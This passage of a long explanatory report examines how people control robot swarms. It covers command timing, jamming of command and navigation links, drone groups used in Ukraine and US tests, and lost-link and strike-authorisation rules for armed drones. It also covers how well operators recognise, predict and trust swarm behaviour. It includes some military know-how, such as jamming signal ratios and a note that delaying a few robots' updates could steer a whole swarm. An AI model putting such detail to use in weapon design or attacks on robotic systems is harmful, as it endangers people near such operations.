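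The evidence for neglect benevolence is in the last two rows. Connectivity measures how well the network of neighbouring robots holds together, and it is zero when the swarm has split. The delay made participants wait to see the effect of a heading command before sending another. They gave about a third fewer of these commands, the robots had more time to agree on a heading after each one, and the swarm held together better.

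But participants still found fewer targets with the delay, so better cohesion did not make up for steering with old information. The search with the most commands was also the most successful. Kolling and colleagues later wrote that the experiment showed that people who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. The 2012 results support this for cohesion but not for targets found. A clearer test would have made some participants wait without also delaying what they saw.

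Participants also differed in when they applied the constraints. Those who did so after most of their heading commands kept the swarm together better, but it strayed further from the course they had ordered. Those who rarely applied them got the robots to agree on a heading 74 per cent of the time, but covered less ground with the six robots needed to detect a target. Participants could trade accurate steering for cohesion and find about as many targets either way, so there was no single right amount of waiting.

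### Learning the best moment

A search has no single correct moment for a command, so it cannot be used to measure how good people's timing is. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) used a simpler task. Participants watched simulated robots move from random positions towards one formation, and chose when to redirect them to a second. The aim was to complete the second formation as soon as possible. In a 2014 paper, Nagavalli and colleagues had worked out how to calculate the best moment for such a swarm, so they could compare people's choices with it.

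The best time to give a command can be well into the manoeuvre. In one simulation that Sycara presented, a command after 10 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. Participants in the 2015 study learned to approximate the best time with practice, although nobody gave them the formula.

This moment is hard to see on a screen. People easily recognise a group when its members move in the same direction, but robots changing formation move in many directions at once. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) therefore compared a display that showed only the robots' positions with one that also showed their velocities and headings. The extra information improved people's timing. It gave them what they needed to predict the swarm's future state themselves, whereas the shadows in the 2012 study showed them a prediction.

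The task left out much of an operator's work. Participants did not have to notice that the mission had changed or decide what the swarm should do instead. They also gave only one command, so the study shows that people can learn to time a familiar manoeuvre, but it does not show that they would wait during a busy mission.

*Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence on patience. In the simulation, 25 small robots tried to gather in one place, but two walls that partly divided the arena got in the way. Without an operator, an average of 42 per cent of the robots were in the largest cluster after ten minutes. Most participants could not see the arena from above. They could connect to one robot at a time, look through its camera or read its other sensors, drive it, and change the behaviour of the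 robots linked to it.

Three experts from the development team waited an average of 43 seconds before doing anything, and gathered 85 per cent of the robots. Untrained people without an overhead view waited between 3.4 and 5.6 seconds, and gathered 51 to 59 per cent in their final trial. The researchers infer from the longer wait that the experts had learned to use neglect benevolence. This is plausible because robots left alone form small clusters, and an operator can then move whole clusters instead of single robots.

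However, untrained people in the same study who could see the whole arena waited much less than the experts, only 11.5 seconds, and did slightly better, gathering 90 per cent. The experts also knew the system well and spent more of their time checking sensors, so their patience may have contributed little to their success. Waiting throughout would not have worked either, because the robots could not reliably get round the walls by themselves.

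### Which swarms benefit from waiting

Sycara reports a proof that every stable linear time-invariant system exhibits neglect benevolence. Such systems settle down by themselves, follow rules that do not change over time, and change at a rate that depends linearly on their current state. The group on the line is one of them. The definition of neglect benevolence requires only one state in which waiting helps, so the proof does not show that waiting always helps. The group on the line meets the definition because waiting helps when the new goal is 5, even though it is a mistake when the new goal is −5.

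In lecture slides, Kolling and colleagues extend the claim to most swarms, including those that gather, spread out or forage, but the proof they cite covers only linear systems. Waiting may matter less in a foraging swarm where each robot can collect things without first agreeing with the others, because a new command has less to disrupt. In the survey, Kolling and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that switching a whole group's behaviour may create more need for waiting than steering the group through leaders.

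In some swarms, waiting can reduce the operator's influence. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm that chooses a site the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore, return to a hub and recruit others to the sites they rated highly. The weaker of two kinds of beacon attracted only robots exploring near it. Hardly any robots were still exploring late in the process, so the beacon would have had almost no effect if the operator had waited for the swarm to settle.

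A stronger beacon, which also sent robots out from the hub, kept working for longer, but this made mistakes more harmful. When a simulated operator lured robots towards a good site surrounded by traps, at least 80 per cent were lost with the stronger beacon and at most 21 per cent with the weaker one. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that designers should limit how strongly an operator can override the swarm, and adjust the limit according to feedback from both the operator and the swarm. This protects the swarm from some bad commands without relying on the operator to hold back, but it also weakens good commands, including one from an operator who knows about a trap.

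*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes earlier research in which a similar balance depended on the terrain. Swarms needed an operator's help among obstacles and narrow passages, but performance fell when people intervened so much that the robots' own algorithms could not take effect.

How long a swarm takes to settle also depends on whether its robots average their headings or copy a leader they recognise. In an example from Sycara, averaging took 4,000 rounds and copying took 20. However, copying makes the swarm spread out more when there are errors.

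There is little evidence from real robots. In a student poster, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, which shares its title with the formal paper, Thome (2014) reports a successful demonstration in which small wheeled robots moved from a square formation into a line. The demonstration illustrated the principle but did not measure how much time waiting saved.

### Leaving the timing to software

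If software can calculate the best moment, the operator could choose the new goal at once and the software could hold the command until then. In the example on the line, the operator could select 5 immediately and let the software switch at 0.67.

In *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, 2017), the operator gives several goals in no particular order, along with a final one, and an algorithm chooses which behaviours to run, in what order and for how long. In effect, the operator only chooses destinations. The algorithm tries to minimise the total time but does not guarantee the best possible schedule.

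Such software needs an accurate model of how the swarm will move, which is harder to obtain in wind and among obstacles than in a simulation. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests a rougher estimate of whether the swarm needs more time, based on the time since the last command, how well the robots are keeping to their course and how closely they are staying together. A display could show this estimate as advice and leave the decision to the operator.

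Delays between robots can also change where a swarm ends up, as well as when it gets there. According to an abstract published by Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli's doctoral research showed that changing only the timing of some robots' updates could change the result the whole swarm agreed on. In the example of three robots in a row, if the robot that starts 60 degrees off course updates its heading only every second round, it keeps its error for longer and pulls the others towards it. The group then settles about 21 degrees from north instead of 9. An attacker who could slow down a few robots might therefore be able to steer the whole swarm.

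### Are swarms too slow for urgent missions?

Waiting is worthwhile in these cases because it gets the swarm to its goal sooner, and Sycara reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. If the group on the line had to reach 5 within one time unit, an operator who switched at once would miss the deadline, and one who waited until 0.67 would meet it. Verbruggen inferred from the need to wait that swarms may be unsuited to time-critical missions, but this does not follow when the mission has a deadline.

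Her inference is stronger for missions whose goal keeps changing. If robots need 20 seconds to settle and their target changes direction every five seconds, the operator must either interrupt them repeatedly or let them follow an outdated order. Knowing the best time to send a command helps little when another will soon replace it. A swarm searching for a missing walker can easily wait 20 seconds, but one trying to intercept a fast drone probably can't.

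Latency adds to the problem, but its effect depends on whether the operator can predict it. If the delay is always ten seconds, the operator can send a command ten seconds early, and software can show where the robots will be when it arrives. The 2012 experiment tested only a constant delay. If a radio link's delay varied from one message to the next, the operator would have to guess when a command would arrive, and the software could only estimate where the robots would be by then. The example on the line shows that a late command can cancel the entire benefit of waiting.

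Some urgent commands need no settling time. A robot can switch off its motors without agreeing on anything with its neighbours, so an operator who sees the swarm heading for a person should send "stop" immediately. But with the delays in the 2012 study, even if the operator reacted instantly, each robot could travel 10 metres between when the danger arose and when it received the command.

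## Keeping control when the link is jammed: drone groups in Ukraine and recent tests

Jamming means drowning out a radio or satellite navigation signal with a stronger one. A "stop" command that arrives ten seconds late still stops the robots, but if an enemy is jamming the radio link, the command may never arrive. A Reuters story in BusinessWorld reports that Ukraine hopes AI-enabled drones will help it overcome increasing Russian jamming and let drones work in larger groups.

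### Three links that can fail

A swarm typically depends on radio contact between the operator and the robots, contact among the robots, and satellite navigation. Any of these can fail while the others keep working.

If the link to the operator fails, the robots get no new orders and the operator gets no reports. Sometimes the link fails in only one direction, because a jammer mainly affects receivers close to it. A jammer near the robots can drown out the operator's commands while the operator, several kilometres away, still receives the robots' video. The operator might then watch a robot head for the wrong building and be unable to turn it back.

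If contact among the robots fails, each robot may still respond to the operator, but the group stops coordinating. In the auction of twelve search strips described earlier, a drone cut off from its neighbours doesn't receive information about which strips they have taken, so two drones may search the same strip while another goes unsearched. To prevent this, the operator would have to direct the drones one by one, which would raise the operator's effort from O(1) to O(*n*).

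Robots can also coordinate by sight. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose wings come in different colours. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. A jammer cannot block this signal, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act before its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

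If satellite navigation fails, robots still receive orders such as "search this block", "keep out of that street" and "fly home", but they can't match them to places because they can't determine their own position. A false navigation signal can be worse than none, because the robot may act on a wrong position without detecting the error. Ukrainian developers are working on drones that navigate by comparing the terrain below with a map. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes navigation software that guides drones to their targets under heavy jamming. Such software replaces satellite navigation, but it doesn't restore contact with the operator.

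### Why a nearby jammer beats a distant operator

In free space, a radio signal spreads out over a sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. If the jammer transmits with power *P*ⱼ from distance *d*ⱼ, and the operator with power *P*ₒ from distance *d*ₒ, a robot receives the two signals in the ratio

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_O}\left(\frac{d_O}{d_J}\right)^2$$

If a jammer 1 km from a drone transmits at the same power as an operator 5 km away, the jammer's signal is (5/1)² = 25 times stronger at the drone. The operator would need 25 times the jammer's power to match it. Directional antennas and frequency-hopping radios can improve the operator's chances, but hills and buildings often make them worse.

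The balance also changes during a flight. Suppose a drone flies 10 km to a point 1 km short of a jammer. After the first kilometre, the operator's signal is 100 times as strong as the jammer's, but by the destination the jammer's is 100 times as strong as the operator's. The link is weakest where the operator is most likely to want to check a target or take over the controls.

Links among the robots are harder to jam because they are short. If two drones are 100 metres apart and a jammer of equal power is 1 km away, each drone receives the other 100 times as strongly as the jammer. Satellite navigation is easier to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. A drone would receive a jammer 10 km away four million times as strongly as a satellite of equal power. Navigation receivers can work with extremely weak signals, but that makes up for only part of the difference.

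A group can therefore remain well coordinated after losing both its operator and satellite positioning. Sending commands by fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming, but the cable to a ground robot can be damaged or cut, as Sam Bendett of the research organisation CNA pointed out, quoted in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). Russian and Ukrainian units often use a drone overhead to help guide such robots.

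### How much the radio channel can carry

Even without jamming, an operator can't receive everything that a large swarm sees. If each of 100 robots sends a 100-byte status report ten times a second, the total is

$$100\times100\times8\times10 = 800{,}000\ \text{bit/s} = 0.8\ \text{Mbit/s}$$

If each robot instead sends video at 2 Mbit/s, the total is 200 Mbit/s, or 250 times as much. These figures leave out the extra data that radios add to manage the traffic. A message relayed from robot to robot over three hops on the same channel takes up three times as much transmission time.

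Robert Tollast writes in a RUSI commentary that high-definition video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, although newer equipment reaches 10 km or more. Early missions using software from Swarmer, the company discussed below, overloaded their networks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

Jamming reduces capacity further. Shannon's formula gives the highest possible data rate for a channel of width *B*:

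$$C = B\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Suppose the channel is 10 MHz wide and the jammer, which here acts as random noise, is 25 times as strong as the operator's signal. *S*/*N* is then 0.04, and the limit is about 0.57 Mbit/s. This is too little for one 2 Mbit/s video, but enough to send a 100-byte command in less than 2 milliseconds. Real radios achieve much less than this limit and may lose the connection. But designers can make short commands much harder to block than video, for example by sending them slowly and repeating them. An operator might therefore still be able to send "stop" but have no video to show when it is needed.

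### Drone groups in Ukraine

Swarmer is a Ukrainian-American company that writes software for drones from many manufacturers. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into how the Ukrainian army uses the software. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces long extracts from the same investigation, including an interview with a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times.

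The officer usually flew three drones and knew of groups of up to eight. Swarmer said it had tested 25. A common mission used one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs against a Russian trench. The operator gave the drones an area to search and the command to engage an enemy position once they spotted it. The reconnaissance drone mapped a route for the bombers, and the drones determined among themselves which would drop its bomb and when. They could also adapt if one ran low on battery.

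This description doesn't make clear whether the operator gave the command to engage in advance or only after seeing what the reconnaissance drone had found. Swarmer says a person authorises the final strike, according to UNITED24 Media. If that person decides after seeing the target, the link has to work over the trench, where Russian jamming is likely to be strongest. If the person decides earlier, the attack can go ahead even if the link fails, but the person has approved a kind of target in an area without seeing this particular one.

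Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, told the news agency AFP about two ways of using the drones. In one, the drones fly to an area by themselves, then human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. He said the technology could not yet be trusted to decide what counts as a valid target. The first method gives people more control during the attack but depends on the link when it is weakest. The second depends less on the link once an operator has chosen a target, so it is better suited to heavy jamming.

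The software was first used in the war to lay mines, which presumably required even less contact because people can choose where the mines should go before take-off. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Swarmer's general approach is for the operator to set the objective and the system to divide the work among the drones, even without satellite navigation or with limited communication. The operator's main chance to influence the mission therefore comes during planning rather than during the flight.

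According to The Straits Times, the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering's system Pasika lets small attack drones find their own way to an area and orbit there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard said it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which could move too fast for drones flown one at a time. Pasika automates the journey, but the drones can't attack without a working command link, however well they coordinate.

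It is harder to establish how widely Ukraine uses such groups. The analysts in the Wall Street Journal's report called Swarmer's missions the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, a 2026 AFP report in The Standard, Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief Andrii Lebedenko said the projects were growing but "not large-scale". Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said drone swarms were being tested. These accounts can all be true, since one unit may have flown a hundred missions routinely without swarms being common across the army.

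Swarmer reports much larger figures. Its founder told Defense One of more than 70,000 operations, and the company claims more than 100,000 missions in Ukraine since April 2024 in its share prospectus (Swarmer, 2026). A counted mission need not involve several coordinating drones, so these totals are weak evidence of swarm use. The founder also said the software had cut crews from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. If such a crew flies the usual group of three drones, that is still one person per drone.

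The most recent official account, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), describes a system that an assault battalion uses to deliver supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. They take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

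The ministry's claim that the drones are "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, which it credits partly to secure communications, is too strong. Flying without satellites protects a drone from jamming of satellite navigation, but the operator still needs a radio link for the last few minutes, and encrypting a signal doesn't prevent a stronger one from drowning it out. The ministry says deliveries doubled within a month but doesn't give the number of deliveries or drones. It also doesn't say whether the drones coordinate with one another, so they may be a centrally planned fleet rather than a swarm in the strict sense.

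### Two tests with Hivemind

The American company Shield AI sells Hivemind, software that flies aircraft and coordinates groups of them. In 2026 it took part in two tests relevant to jamming, though almost all the evidence comes from the companies involved.

The defence contractor L3Harris (2026) announced in July that it had flown Hivemind on its Green Wolf drone together with DiSCO, a system that collects information about radio signals. Drones carrying sensors detected unknown signals, identified what kind of threat they posed and shared the results. Hivemind then rerouted the drones behind them through an area it classified as safe. According to L3Harris, no person intervened. The companies had tested the combination in simulation in February.

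L3Harris doesn't say how many drones took part or whether anyone cut the operator's link. Its statement therefore supports only the claim that a group can react to radio threats on a test range without waiting for a person to plan a new route. According to the Polish technology publication CHIP, the most important result is that onboard software took over part of the signal analysis and route planning from the operator.

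This speeds up the reaction, but the operator may have chosen the original route for reasons that were never entered into the software. An operator might, for example, send armed drones the long way round to keep them away from a village. Unless someone had marked the village as a no-go zone, software that looks only for a path free of jammers could send them straight over it. Hivemind can avoid such zones if someone defines them before the link fails. In earlier flights in Spain with another aircraft, it stayed inside some areas and outside others that people had defined, according to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*.

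In June, MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) reported on the other test, which took place in Oklahoma and aimed to keep the operator in contact with the drones. A V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, relayed messages between a ground station and several Hornets, faster drones from the European company Destinus. The operators loaded mission plans before take-off and sent changes during the flight. Shield AI says that a Hornet received a new target location and planned its own low route there, and that the operator still decided whether to attack.

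The distance formula shows how relays help and why one may not be enough. Suppose the operator, the robots and the jammer are in a straight line, with the robots 5 km from the operator and the jammer 1 km beyond them. All transmitters have equal power. A relay 3 km along the line receives the operator's and the jammer's signals equally strongly, but at the robots the jammer's signal is still four times as strong as the relay's. Moving the relay closer to the robots strengthens the signal they receive from it, but weakens the signal it receives from the operator. With two relays, at 2.8 and 4.2 km, the command is slightly stronger than the jamming at every step. A relay high in the air may do better than this flat example suggests, because hills and buildings are less likely to block its signals.

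Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*, which is based on the company's announcement, describes the relay as part of a mesh network, in which messages can take another path if one connection fails. Neither this article nor Shield AI's account describes anyone jamming the network during the test. The test therefore shows that an operator can redirect the Hornets through a relay, but not how much jamming the connection would survive.

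Shield AI also says that Hivemind already pilots one-way attack drones in Ukraine without satellite navigation or communications. If so, an operator can't correct or recall those drones after losing contact. American forces may learn more from another project, in which Hivemind is to fly LUCAS attack drones. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* reported plans for a demonstration in autumn 2026 in which one operator would control a swarm. Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had picked its software, but a Pentagon official said only that the department had "taken the initial step to integrate and assess" it.

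### Searching on without a network

In December 2019, researchers from Northwestern University tested their control method at the third OFFSET exercise, where they could observe what happens when robots lose contact with one another. They worked with Raytheon BBN, which led the CCAST team. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes how an operator shaded the important parts of a map on a tablet. Each rover then tried to spend time in each part in proportion to that part's importance.

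Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, express the difference between what the operator drew and what the robots have done as

$$\mathcal{E}=q\sum_k \Lambda_k\,(c_k-\phi_k)^2$$

The numbers φₖ describe the operator's drawing as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The numbers *c*ₖ describe where the robots have spent their time in the same way. The weights Λₖ make broad patterns count for more than fine ones, and *q* scales the total. Each rover calculates its own movements to reduce the weighted difference between *c*ₖ and φₖ. While the network works, the rovers share their *c*ₖ values so that each can account for where the others have been. A rover that loses contact continues with only its own record.

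Suppose an operator wants two rovers to spend 75 per cent of their time near some buildings and 25 per cent in a field. With a working network, one rover could stay at the buildings for an hour while the other split the hour equally between the two places. Together they would spend 90 of 120 minutes at the buildings, or 75 per cent. Without a network, each rover would spend 45 minutes at the buildings and 15 in the field. The total is the same, but both rovers have to travel between the two places and may search the same corner. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that rovers out of contact duplicate work, but argue that this is often desirable because the task still gets done.

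Meyer and colleagues report that the rovers kept covering the area through long network failures. They had not expected this, and their best guess was that the required coverage changes much more slowly than the robots move. In their simulations, swarms of 10, 25 and 50 robots all took about 20 minutes to match a drawing, so a one-minute interruption would be short by comparison.

The field evidence is modest. The team started with four rovers, but hardware faults at one point left it with only two. Meyer and colleagues do not say how long the network failures lasted or how much these reduced coverage, and they describe no jamming. The rovers also had satellite positioning, which they needed to stay within the test area. Jamming that blocked both the network and the satellite signals would have been a much harder test.

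The rovers could manage without the operator because the order remained valid. In another part of the exercise, the researchers simulated a valuable object in the middle of the area, and the rovers gathered around it. The researchers then changed the object into a device that would disable any robot that stayed near it. The rovers received the update and took about 40 seconds to move away. A rover out of contact would have kept returning to the device, because its last instructions still marked the place as important.

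### What a robot does when contact ends

Designers have to decide a robot's lost-link behaviour in advance, meaning what it does if it loses contact with the operator. According to Defence Blog, the usual options for a Hornet are to continue its stored mission or return home. A robot can also land or wait for the link to recover. The table compares these choices for a flying robot.

| Behaviour | What it requires | Effect on the mission | Who may be at risk |
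|---|---|---|---|
| Return | A known position and enough battery | Ends it for that robot | The crew, if the robot is armed or an enemy follows it |
| Wait | Enough battery | Pauses it | People below if the battery runs out |
| Land | Clear ground | Ends it, perhaps with the loss of the robot | People below, and anyone who finds its payload |
| Continue | A known position and orders that are still valid | Keeps it going | People along the route and at the destination |

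Returning depends on navigation, which an enemy may be jamming at the same time, so it may be less safe than it looks. A returning drone can also lead the enemy to the crew's hiding place. If many drones return together, they may crowd the launch area, as at Fort Campbell. If a drone carrying medical supplies turns back, it puts the person waiting for them at risk.

Waiting works well when the interruption is short, for example because the robot has flown behind a hill, but badly against a jammer that stays on. A small drone that waits for ten minutes may no longer have enough power to return. Landing in open country may mean losing only the drone. Landing on a busy road could kill someone, and a drone that lands with a bomb leaves the bomb for others to find.

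Continuing a mission when the link is jammed is a good choice for a camera drone searching an empty wood, but it could be a terrible one for an armed drone. A single robot can combine behaviours, for example by finishing its search but turning back before an attack. Tollast points out that it isn't technically difficult to make drones change route or return to the operator when they encounter electronic warfare.

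In a swarm, robots also lose contact at different times. If each follows its own rule, five of twelve drones might turn back while the other seven carry on with a plan made for twelve. As long as the drones can reach one another, those in contact with the operator can pass on orders, and none needs to treat the link as lost. If the whole group loses contact with the operator, the drones could still choose one behaviour together. If they also lose contact with one another, they can't agree on what to do, and the operator would have to expect some drones in the wood, some on their way home and some on the ground.

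An enemy can also exploit a cautious rule. If drones turn back after 30 seconds without contact, an enemy who knows this can repel the whole group by jamming it for 30 seconds. An army under constant jamming therefore has a strong reason to choose "continue", even on missions where its soldiers would prefer to keep the final decision.

### Permission to attack or a chance to stop it

More autonomy keeps a mission going when the link fails, but nobody can then correct or stop it. How serious this is depends on what the drones are programmed to do when they receive no reply from the operator. A drone can be set to attack only if the operator approves the target, or to attack unless the operator objects. Both rules give the same results when the link is perfect and the operator is attentive.

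Suppose a unit plans 100 attacks, an operator with a working link would stop 10 of them, and the link fails in 30 cases chosen at random. On average, the operator would have stopped 3 of these 30 attacks and allowed the other 27. If the drones need approval to attack, they abandon all 30, including the 27 the operator wanted. If they attack unless the operator objects, they carry out all 30, including the 3 the operator would have stopped.

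These numbers are invented, and real failures aren't random. Jamming is likely to be heaviest where there is fighting, and people there may be fleeing or surrendering, so the share of attacks that should be stopped could be higher among those 30. The outcomes also differ in importance. Losing 27 deliveries of drinking water to prevent 3 from going to the wrong place would be foolish, but 3 strikes on civilians may well outweigh 27 missed attacks on empty trenches. Even without a legal duty to be able to stop an attack, this is a reason to set the rule separately for each kind of mission.

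Some weapons leave no such choice after launch. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone that Russia also uses, follows a route its crew loads before launch. A drone that takes no orders in flight has no command link to jam, though an enemy can still disrupt its satellite navigation. Its crew can't call it back if a school bus stops beside the target. Many Shaheds launched together are not a swarm, but an operator who lost contact with a swarm couldn't recall it either.

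An operator can limit the danger by giving permission that expires, such as "attack vehicles in this field for the next five minutes". The drones can check the time without a radio link and turn back when the permission expires. Five minutes may be reasonable for a bunker, which can't move. But in that time a person can walk about 400 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can drive more than 4 kilometres, so a field that held only military vehicles when the operator looked may also contain civilian ones when the drones arrive. The drones must also be able to locate the edge of the field. A drone that follows its orders exactly may still attack vehicles in the next field if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation and the drone's estimate of its position is 200 metres off.

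## Whether people can recognise and predict what a swarm is doing

An operator whose link still works can renew or withdraw an order, but must first work out from a screen what the robots are doing. According to Verbruggen, the operator needs to have a good understanding of the swarm's present state, what its different behaviours look like, and what the next command is likely to do. Operators struggle to gain this understanding in practice.

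A glance at the screen may not be enough to tell what a swarm is doing, as a small example shows. Six robots in a row have been ordered to gather. Each can sense other robots up to 5 metres away in either direction. In each round, every robot moves to the midpoint between the outermost robots it can sense, counting itself. The table gives the robots' positions in metres for two starting arrangements.

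| Round | Gap of 4 metres in the middle | Gap of 6 metres in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12 | 0, 2, 4, 10, 12, 14 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9 | no further change |
| 3 | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | no further change |
| 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | no further change |

Both groups follow the same rule, but the first ends up in one place and the second in two places 10 metres apart. On a 23-inch screen showing 200 metres of ground, the two gaps would differ by about 5 millimetres. An operator who noticed the difference would also need to know the robots' sensing range to see why it matters. After one round, the second group even looks tidier than the first.

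### Recognising a behaviour among random robots

In his 2017 dissertation, Walker tested how disordered a swarm can be before people stop recognising its behaviour. He recruited 72 people online and showed them 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Some robots gathered, flocked in a common direction or dispersed, while the rest moved at random. Participants had to name the behaviour and could answer at any time.

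The difficulty depended on each person's answers. In the first video of each behaviour, half of the robots moved at random. After a correct answer, that share rose halfway to 100 per cent in the next video of the same behaviour, so someone who made no mistakes saw 50, 75, 87.5 and then about 94 per cent. After a wrong answer, it fell halfway back to 50 per cent. Everyone saw each behaviour six times, plus six videos in which all the robots moved at random.

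On average, people still recognised a behaviour when 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random, which left about 300 robots following the rule. Gathering was the easiest to recognise, and flocking and dispersing did not differ significantly in difficulty. Many participants said they looked at the whole picture instead of single robots, and several had deliberately unfocused their eyes.

Flocking was the only behaviour that people who watched for longer were clearly better at recognising. Flocking robots need time to align, and until they do there is little common movement to see. But viewing time accounted for only about 16 per cent of the differences between people, and those who watched for longer may have done better simply because they were more careful.

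The 85 per cent may be slightly generous, because Walker took each person's last correct answer as their limit, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Participants were also less accurate on the videos that contained no behaviour, though the comparison is a little unfair because the other videos included easy ones that nobody got wrong. These errors mean that participants sometimes saw order in random movement, and an operator who does the same may wait for a swarm to finish a behaviour it never started.

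People outside the operating team have even less information about what a swarm is doing. Verbruggen warns that a foreign army might mistake an unarmed swarm that strays into its airspace for an attack.

### Predicting where the swarm will end up

In Walker's second experiment, 26 people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds at a time. They drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end, and could redraw it as often as they liked. Walker scored each drawing by its overlap with the swarm's actual final outline:

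$$A=\frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

A perfect drawing scores 100 per cent, and one that misses the swarm completely scores 0.

| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Gathering | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

Early predictions are the most useful to an operator because they leave time to act. For flocking, they were also by far the least accurate. Before the robots had agreed on a direction, participants had to judge which way the robots would go and how far they would get.

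Gathering had been the easiest behaviour to recognise but was much harder to predict than dispersing. Part of the reason is the scoring, because the same error lowers the score more when the final outline is small. If a swarm ends up in a square 10 metres wide and someone draws a square of the right size 3 metres too far to one side, the score is 54 per cent. With a square 40 metres wide, the same mistake gives 86 per cent. Because of this effect, which Walker himself points out, the table doesn't prove that people understand dispersing better.

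Prediction appears to be harder than recognition. People could name a behaviour even when most robots were ignoring it, but they could not predict very accurately where it would lead even when every robot was taking part. These results come from two experiments with different people, swarm sizes and scoring methods, so they cannot show how much harder prediction is. Engineers can use proofs and simulations to predict what a swarm will do, but an operator often has to rely on judgement during a mission.

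Training might help, but Walker's experiments don't show whether it does. Participants in the prediction study had only three practice trials, and he did not compare trained with untrained people. Practice did improve people's timing in the experiment on changing formations, but watching a swarm may not be enough. In the experiment where people herded 25 robots around two walls, participants who could see the whole arena in their first trial did not learn faster than those who never saw it, according to lecture slides by Kolling and colleagues.

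A behaviour that surprises a beginner may not surprise an expert. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) argues that the type of emergence depends on what the observer perceives and knows, even when the group behaves the same way. It quotes the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson's suggestion that emergence would then be "a measure of our ignorance". On this view, an operator who learned the robots' sensing range in the six-robot example would not be surprised when they split into two groups.

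### Trusting a swarm because it looks orderly

Operators who can't easily tell how well a swarm is doing may judge it by its appearance. *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a simulated search mission, people's trust in the swarm depended more on how well the robots' headings were aligned and how widely they were spread than on how many targets the robots found.

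A follow-up study, *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018), varied who steered the swarm. Twenty people supervised 32 simulated robots that searched for 100 hidden targets, and rated their trust from −10 to +10 at least every 30 seconds. The participant chose the swarm's heading in one condition, a search algorithm chose it in another, and the two shared the steering in the third. Within trials, trust was barely related to the swarm's results. The average correlation was −0.08 when people steered, −0.01 when they shared the steering and 0.14 when the algorithm steered, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

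Across the three conditions, though, trust was higher when more targets were found. When people steered, they found 74 targets and their trust averaged 5.1. When the algorithm steered, it found 56 and trust averaged 2.6. Nam and colleagues think people mainly disliked having no control. The shared condition supports this, because trust there was about the same whether the person or the algorithm was steering at the time.

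The researchers explain the weak correlations by saying that a swarm's performance is hard to perceive, but participants could see the number of targets found on the screen. They could not see how many targets a good search would have found in the same area. Three targets in a minute may be excellent in an almost empty area and poor in one with many targets, whereas scattered headings look bad in any area.

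An operator who judges a swarm by its appearance may leave a neat formation alone while it crosses ground with no targets, or interrupt an untidy swarm that is finding them. A flock that has just received a new heading looks disorderly because its robots are still averaging their directions. If this makes the operator distrust the swarm and send a correction, the robots have to start again and look disorderly for longer, which could prompt another correction. None of these studies tested for such a loop, but it follows from combining their results with those on neglect benevolence.

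It is less clear which features put people off. In the 2018 study, the robots' headings were slightly more scattered when participants steering by themselves gave corrections, but less scattered when participants sharing the steering did so. The statistical tests also treated more than a million records, taken 60 times a second from 20 people, as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

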